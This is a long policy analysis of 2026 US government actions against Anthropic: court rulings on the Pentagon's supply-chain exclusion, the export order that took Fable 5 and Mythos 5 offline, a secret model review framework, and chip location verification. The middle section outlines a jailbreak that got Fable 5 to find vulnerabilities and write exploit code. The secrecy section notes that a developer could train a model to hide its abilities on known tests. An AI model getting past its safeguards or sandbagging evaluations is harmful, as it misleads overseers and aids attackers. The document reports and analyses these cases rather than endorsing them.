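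The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Section 4713 allows notice and a chance to respond to come after an exclusion when a national security need is urgent. The process was slow, since Anthropic reported receiving the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration only on 4 June, three months after the exclusion. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI.

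Henderson dissented solely over the meaning of "supply chain risk". She concluded from the wording and the legislative history that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who use deception. At the hearing in May, she had said, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She objected mainly to the consequences of the majority's definition. Under that definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits on its product becomes a certain manipulator, not just a possible one, as soon as the Pentagon finds those limits unreasonable. Most AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the definition could cover nearly all of them. But Henderson did not adopt Anthropic's constitutional arguments, and no judge on the panel found that the Pentagon had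 retaliated.

### How both rulings can stand

The courts reviewed different acts under different laws. Lin could not review the exclusion under section 4713, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to do so. The D.C. Circuit was not reviewing the President's order to civilian agencies or Hegseth's ban on contractors. An exclusion can be lawful under a statute about "any person" but unlawful under one about "an adversary". If both rulings survive, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but civilian agencies can buy Claude and defence contractors can use it in their other business.

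The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. Both courts judged the same officials' conduct in the same dispute, but Lin found that the officials were punishing public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that they were responding to a refused contract term. The scope of each case may matter, since Lin considered the measures together, including a ban that the government could not defend, while the appeals judges reviewed a narrower and more ordinary purchasing decision. Neither court has to follow the other, because appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit.

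The government appealed against Lin's March injunction, but the Ninth Circuit paused that appeal at both sides' request to wait for the D.C. Circuit. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the panel relied on a dictionary for key points, although Congress's records describe a different kind of threat.

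### What it took to expose a motive

Retaliation is often hard to prove because officials can give a respectable reason for almost any decision. In this case, a court obtained the memorandum, compared it with the emails and public posts, and showed that the officials' reasons had changed. Lin issued her first order only 17 days after Anthropic sued, but her full findings came six months after the announcements. The exclusion under section 4713 stayed in force the whole time. A smaller company that depended on military customers might have gone out of business before the judgment.

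Officials also made this case unusually easy to prove. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, criticises them for making flimsy security allegations against businesses and abusing those businesses on social media, but the posts were some of Anthropic's best evidence. A more careful Secretary could have ordered a risk assessment first, had the right official sign it, left out any mention of the press, and announced nothing. The company would then have suffered much the same loss, with far less evidence to show a judge.

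A claim of national security can also limit what a court examines. Under the majority's reading of section 4713, judges deciding whether a risk exists don't need to know why a supplier set its limits, and they defer to the Pentagon on how serious the risk is. Anthropic could still bring a First Amendment claim, but the claim failed once the majority accepted that the real reason for the blacklisting was the contract term Anthropic had refused. An official who wants to punish a critic therefore has a strong incentive to find a contract term the critic won't sign.

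Overlapping powers make this easier. Hegseth used two laws with similar purposes, and his loss under one did not restore Anthropic's access to Pentagon work. In June the government used a third power, issuing an export order against the company. A legislature achieves little by carefully limiting one power if an official can do the same thing under a looser one.

Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. Discouraging people from speaking up would also hurt any safety regulator that relies on voluntary reports.

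### Whether a military may choose its suppliers

The strongest argument for the Pentagon is that no company has a right to sell it software. Soldiers may die if a system refuses an instruction, and an elected government should decide how to fight, not a company's executives. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a "veto power" over military operations. The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what the limits prohibited. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. On this view, the dispute was over who decides how the military uses the software, and a customer may insist on making that decision itself.

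Lin accepted most of this. She called the Pentagon "undisputedly free" to choose its AI supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. But declining to buy from a company is different from declaring it a threat to national security and telling thousands of other firms to avoid it. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* also distinguishes the government's public break with Anthropic from an ordinary winding down of the relationship.

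Government lawyers replied that ending the Pentagon's own contracts with Anthropic would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors supply. This is a real difficulty because modern software often contains components from many companies, and Section 4713 addresses it by letting an agency exclude subcontractors. But Lin noted that Michael's memorandum never mentioned the problem and that ordinary procurement rules already appear to cover risks from subcontractors. A narrower order, limited to Claude in military systems and issued after hearing Anthropic's reply, would have met the Pentagon's practical need and been much harder to attack as retaliation.

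### Surveillance limits in a company's contract

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of Anthropic. But even someone who wants the company to win both cases may be uneasy about the contract clause it was defending, because a citizen's protection from mass surveillance should not depend on a software contract. The people under surveillance are not parties to the contract and can't enforce it. Anthropic can give up the clause in its next negotiation, and the government can turn to a supplier that never asked for one. Even while the clause is in force, Anthropic cannot see whether the Pentagon is complying with it.

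Amodei's concern was about surveillance that existing law permits, so Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is already illegal does not address it. An agency may be able to collect scattered records lawfully, and AI makes it far easier to combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life. Only Congress can restrict this practice for every agency and supplier. Until it does, a company's refusal can delay a harmful use and bring it to public attention, as Anthropic's did, but refusing hurts the company and benefits competitors that agree.

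## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline, and the unpublished review framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that provided for voluntary government testing of AI models before release and expressly created no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, and the company had to withdraw them worldwide. The department lifted the ban after 18 days. In August the White House finished rules for reviewing future models but has refused to publish them. Unlike the Pentagon case, which was about what the government buys, these powers affect what everyone else can use.

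### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mainly about cybersecurity. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models cross the threshold after consulting other officials.

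They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before any other outsider. The developer and officials would then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model early and could use it to strengthen their defences.

The NSA probably knows more about cyberattacks than any civilian agency, but putting it in charge has drawbacks. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold, and that outsiders can't comment on the criteria as they could on an ordinary federal standard. Foreign developers may also hesitate to hand their models to an American intelligence agency.

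Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This provision covers only section 3, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. A company that had to seek permission under export law therefore could not use section 3(c) to object.

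### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use it. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

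On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

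An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, prohibiting it from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone that night.

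Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. A second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed offline.

On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models, dedicated staff and significant compute for testing and research. Some of these commitments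 continued nearly two years of joint testing, but the order, which covered only two models, had helped to produce commitments that also applied to future ones.

### How an is-informed letter works

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a tool of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS usually restricts a technology by adding it to a public list. An is-informed letter lets it restrict something that isn't on the list, in five steps:

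1. BIS decides that there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching a prohibited user or serving a prohibited purpose. The rule cited in June, section 744.22, concerns the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.
2. It privately informs one company that it needs a licence for the exports in question.
3. The requirement takes effect immediately. BIS does not have to publish a draft and invite comments.
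4. The company must stop those exports or apply for a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they don't have to approve the letter itself.
5. The requirement lasts until BIS withdraws it. The June letter applied "until further notice".

BIS has fairly regularly sent such letters to American chip companies about particular Chinese customers that might be involved in weapons programmes, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Speed and secrecy make sense in those cases because a customer who saw a draft rule could stock up before it took effect.

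The June letter was much broader. BIS invoked a rule about a few countries' intelligence services to restrict every foreigner, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. The letter also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

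### Whether using a model remotely is an export

An is-informed letter can restrict only exports. When someone abroad uses Fable 5, they send text to a data centre and receive text back, while the model stays where it is. Lawyers disagree about whether that counts as an export.

Under the "deemed exports" rule in export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The argument therefore depends on what "release" means. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers model weights the clearest case. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run a copy. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees.

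One way to extend the law to ordinary users is to argue from distillation, the training of a new model on an existing model's answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. If a competitor can reproduce much of a model from enough of its answers, then giving that competitor access arguably releases the technology gradually.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that it can run. Experts can laboriously reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude object code. BIS also said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The comparison is imperfect, because distillation may work better than reverse engineering.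 But the risk comes from people who send enormous numbers of questions, so it would justify a limit on bulk use much more easily than a ban on a single question from a Canadian accountant.

The government could instead treat a model's answers as the export. Rozenshtein notes that the rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. An answer that helped a foreign user build such software might qualify, and the user would certainly have received it. This theory fits the danger better, but the letter restricted whole models rather than particular kinds of answers, and it identified no controlled item that the models would help someone build. To justify blocking every answer, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones.

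The department's past guidance also weakens its position. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions are still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology and would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

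However, Congress wrote the 2018 law to deal with new technologies, and the old opinions predate models that can find and exploit vulnerabilities for a user abroad. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence. Three days after the order, before its text was public, Rozenshtein found the legal framework "facially plausible". The Harvard Law Review contributor, who had the text, called the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain".

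The department's case is strongest for model weights and arguable for answers that help build cyberweapons. It is weakest for ordinary remote use, which made up nearly everything the order stopped.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly gave the government's account, and unnamed officials added details. Anthropic gave its own account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and in a later post.

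| | The government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak did | It enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" | It revealed a few minor flaws in software and, in one case, produced code to exploit one |
| Comparison with other models | Other models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos | Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code |
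| What happened before the order | Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | Officials set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details |
| What should have happened | Anthropic should have fixed the problem or paused access | A narrow jailbreak should not lead to a recall |

Officials may have worried more about what the safeguards were holding back than about the flaws that Amazon found. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards. A trick that gets past those safeguards is more worrying than the same trick in a weaker model, because another trick might get further.

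Anthropic replies that jailbreaks differ greatly in what they unlock. It had set Fable 5's safeguards to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says Amazon's technique unlocked only requests within that margin. Nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

The available evidence favours Anthropic on what the technique achieved. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She thought the government's response "seems way out of line" with the findings. But Anthropic showed her the report, and the comparison with other models is also Anthropic's. The company's first statement mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws, and its 30 June account added the exploit code.

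It is less clear whether Anthropic should have paused the model when officials asked. By the end of June it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. A fix was therefore possible within weeks, but Anthropic may not have been able to produce one in an afternoon, especially if officials would not describe the threat.

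Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, either the centre changed its view or the decision was based on someone else's assessment.

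Some people suspected that the June order was retaliation, since it followed the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's main investors, and two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to hold back a model too. Internal emails and memoranda exposed officials' reasoning in the Pentagon case, but nobody obtained similar documents about the June order, so its motive remains uncertain.

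Amazon's role raises a separate concern about the government relying on companies for information. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that when private, unvalidated corporate claims determine public outcomes, the government has already been captured. Amazon may have acted responsibly, but a less scrupulous company could use the same route to get a competitor's product withdrawn.

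### Congress, the courts and other departments

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence showed a risk of military intelligence use, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem. They also asked who could restore access and by what criteria, and whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies. The members wanted a reply by 26 June, but their letter couldn't compel one.

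The only court challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (MLex, 2026) reported that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it had built into its platform. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the statutes the government might rely on. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to annul the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction.

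Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so the department can use the same reading of export law again. If it lifts the next order within a few weeks, the courts may not rule on that one either.

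Kessler testified that the order went through no interagency review and that none was required. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules that apply equally to everyone.

Access returned because Anthropic and the government reached an agreement. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense daily talks between them. The department that had imposed the order also decided whether Anthropic had done enough to end it.

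### Speed and due process in an emergency

If a jailbreak really turns a public model into a cyberweapon, officials may have only hours to act. Instructions for the jailbreak can spread online quickly, and Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Making an ordinary rule takes months, and even a short hearing beforehand could give attackers time to use the model. American law lets the government act first in a real emergency and hear objections afterwards.

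But an emergency is only a reason to delay a hearing. Once Anthropic had switched the models off, an independent expert or judge could have examined Amazon's report without prolonging the danger, but nobody outside the negotiations had that job. The letter had no expiry date and no published standard for lifting it.

The shutdown also created security problems. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems lost access to it for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that a ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and Lutnick did not exempt them until 26 June. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to build up its own AI.

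A narrower order might have avoided much of this. Officials could have told Anthropic to block Amazon's technique or suspend hacking-related requests while experts checked the report. These measures would have left a gap if the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks claimed, so the government would still need the power to order a complete shutdown in the worst cases. An order that expired after a few days unless an independent body renewed it would allow a fast response without leaving the matter to negotiation.

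Anthropic does not object to the power itself. Days before the letter, Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models based on third-party assessments, with protection against political favouritism. Rasser wants a permanent review agency with a range of emergency remedies. Several bills in Congress would replace improvised orders with a power defined by law.

### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

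On 26 June, the day Lutnick let some organisations use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news". The government cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

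Adam Conner, who wrote that article for the left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single one created it. Officials' statements support his argument. After lifting the June order, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. In July a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's pathway.

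Supporters of the arrangement can point out that OpenAI's delay lasted only 12 days and that no law forces a developer to submit a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a purely voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. The threat of an export order makes refusal less likely. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that the president may need a temporary power to restrict models.

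Even so, developers would probably be better off under a formal licensing system. Licence applicants can usually read the criteria, get a written decision and appeal it. Developers waiting for informal approval bear much the same burden without those rights.

### What is known about the framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies reviewed the draft at a meeting in Washington. The White House had no plans to show it to anyone except companies that might take part (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

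According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the unpublished framework applies to closed models (those whose weights the developer does not publish) that are state-of-the-art and present a national security risk. One source who knew what officials had told companies said the officials had not clearly defined either criterion. Developers submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and an assortment of officials, not a single agency, reviews them. If these reports are right, a developer that disagreed with the result might not know which official to question or what standard to cite.

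The framework reportedly covers only closed models, which also leaves a gap. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the model ran on computers the company controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, so testing before release matters even more for open models.

Keeping the framework secret gives an advantage to the companies that have read it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that developers of open models were largely absent from the preview. A large developer can plan its launch around the review, while a smaller one may not know whether the review applies to it. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the text.

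### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest, as *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows.

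In September the two sides reached an agreement in the case, but the administration then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found (60 pages). Its grounds included national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential and legal advice.

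Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list the government supplied describing the records. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access to a model. The first dates from 25 June, so officials were approving individual recipients more than a month before they finished the framework. The only record the government identified on legal authority is a draft executive order from 24 May, which it also withheld.

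### What secrecy can protect

There are good reasons to keep cyber tests secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them, or to hide what it can do. Some tests may use unpatched software flaws, and attackers could learn from detailed results which model is most worth stealing. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding such information could become targets.

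The names of trusted partners are sensitive for similar reasons. The government says it derived them from confidential customer lists that developers submitted for national security purposes. Publishing the list would also let hackers see which organisations had access to powerful models before release.

None of this obviously justifies withholding the whole framework. Executive Order 14409 called for classified benchmarks, but it did not require the voluntary framework to be secret. Exam boards keep their questions secret but publish the syllabus, the marking rules and the appeals procedure. The White House could likewise publish who makes each decision, how long a review may take and how a developer can contest the result, without helping anyone attack a computer. It says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it cannot release any part separately. All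 seven pages could conceivably be that sensitive, but the public cannot check the claim.

Secrecy about the partners makes favouritism especially hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a rejected organisation could not compare its treatment with anyone else's. An inspector with a security clearance could make that comparison without publishing the names, if the inspector saw the refusals as well as the approvals.

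## Tracking where AI chips are: the Chip Security Act

The June order worked within hours because Anthropic ran its models on computers it controlled. The US government has no comparable power over chips that have left the country. Smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China despite American export controls. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was preparing to vote on in December 2026, would require a way to verify that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not gone to a prohibited country.

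### How many chips smugglers take to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI made one estimate from indictments and press investigations, which together describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, and another from the number of sellers in China and the size of their deals. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%.

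Two cases make up most of the known total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Megaspeed figures come from journalists, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips reached China.

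In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that long supply chains make smuggling easier. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, which may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, looks for diversion using licensing data, intelligence, tips and occasional checks abroad. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, according to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025).

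Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening. In *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, Caro (2026) argues that Nvidia grew rich on a business model that never required it to know where its chips ended up.

### The bill and its place in the defence budget

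Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement they needed, agreed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators released the defence bill on 8 December. It included the Act and two other bills restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines. The defence bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to both chambers for final votes, according to *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026).

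Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that this route has stifled debate about the act's drawbacks. The objection is fair on the procedural view of legitimacy, although the unanimous committee vote suggests few legislators had doubts.

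*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), Representative Bill Huizenga's June version of the act, shows in detail how it would work, though negotiators may have changed the wording since. It covers advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, that companies design or market for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors, network switches and every chip inside the United States. Its "destinations of concern" are countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and any other country the Commerce Secretary chooses to add.

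The Secretary would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. Four kinds qualify:

1. Inspectors periodically visit the data centre and count the chips.
2. An American company, its subsidiary or another organisation the Secretary considers reliable attests periodically that it can account for all of them. An American company must also certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips.
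3. The chip answers signals from a trusted server, which works out from the delay how far away the chip can be.
4. The company uses some other method that the Secretary accepts as showing, with "significant confidence", that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

The Secretary can set different requirements for different regions and companies. It makes sense to check a new reseller near the Chinese border more strictly than a large American cloud company. But an official could also use this discretion to burden a company that criticised the administration. The permitted grounds include "foreign policy objectives", which a court would struggle to test.

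The June version of the act lets the Secretary decide whether companies must report problems to the government. The final rule "may include" a duty to inform BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip is outside prohibited countries, or when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would first get a reasonable time to find and repair faults. The committee's March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), made reporting compulsory. Rehman also objects to the timetable. The 2025 bill gave officials 180 days to introduce the first mechanisms, half the time they would have now.

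### How a reply reveals a chip's location

The signalling method, usually called ping-based location verification, relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works in five steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance.
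3. The server measures how long the reply took.
4. It multiplies half of that time by the speed of the signal, which gives the greatest possible distance to the chip.
5. Other servers do the same. Each one draws a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server, because light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go there and back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 400 kilometres. The 600-kilometre limit holds for any connection, but the chip could be more than 400 kilometres away if part of the route used a faster radio link. The chip is usually closer than either limit, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to compute its signature.

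Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses Malaysia as an example. If the server in this calculation were in Kuala Lumpur, the reply would rule out mainland China, which is more than 1,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 12 milliseconds. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so the area within 400 kilometres of a server there would include a good deal of Chinese territory. Officials would need faster replies or more servers to tell the two countries apart.

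A smuggler can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer, because the reply can't travel faster than physics allows. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at showing that it has been smuggled. A slow reply might come from China, or from a Malaysian data centre with a congested network. A chip that never replies might have been smuggled, or it might be switched off or broken.

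The main way to cheat is to steal the key from a chip. A small computer in Malaysia could then use it to answer the server while the chip worked in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by tiny quirks in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

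These checks show which region a chip is in, but not what it is computing or who is using it. The chip's reply contains only a signature, which is the same whether the chip is training a model or forecasting the weather, so monitoring the work requires different technology. If a Chinese company rented a chip in Malaysia over the internet, the result of the check would not change, and only the cloud company's customer records could reveal the rental.

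### What CSET's study found

In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed five ways of locating a chip: inspections in person, by mail or by video, software that tracks a company's inventory, and geolocation. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping checks, a form of geolocation, passed all four tests. The others all fell short on security, including satellite positioning, which is easier to fake than the signal delay measured by a ping check.

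The bill is more permissive, since it would also accept an attestation from a company that controls its own chips. An attestation takes little effort and may be adequate from an American cloud company with a lot to lose. It would be much less reliable from a company whose employees were involved in the smuggling, as prosecutors allege Supermicro's were.

To compare the costs of inspections and ping checks, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would find. Inspections never found more chips per dollar than ping checks. CSET concludes that the best system would probably use ping checks and a small number of inspections. It puts the number of servers needed for ping checks at 39 to 500. At Transformer's figure of about $25,000 per server per year, 500 servers would cost around $12.5 million a year. That is about 0.5% of the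 value of the chips in the Supermicro case ($2.5 billion), but it excludes the cost of changing the chips' code and investigating alarms.

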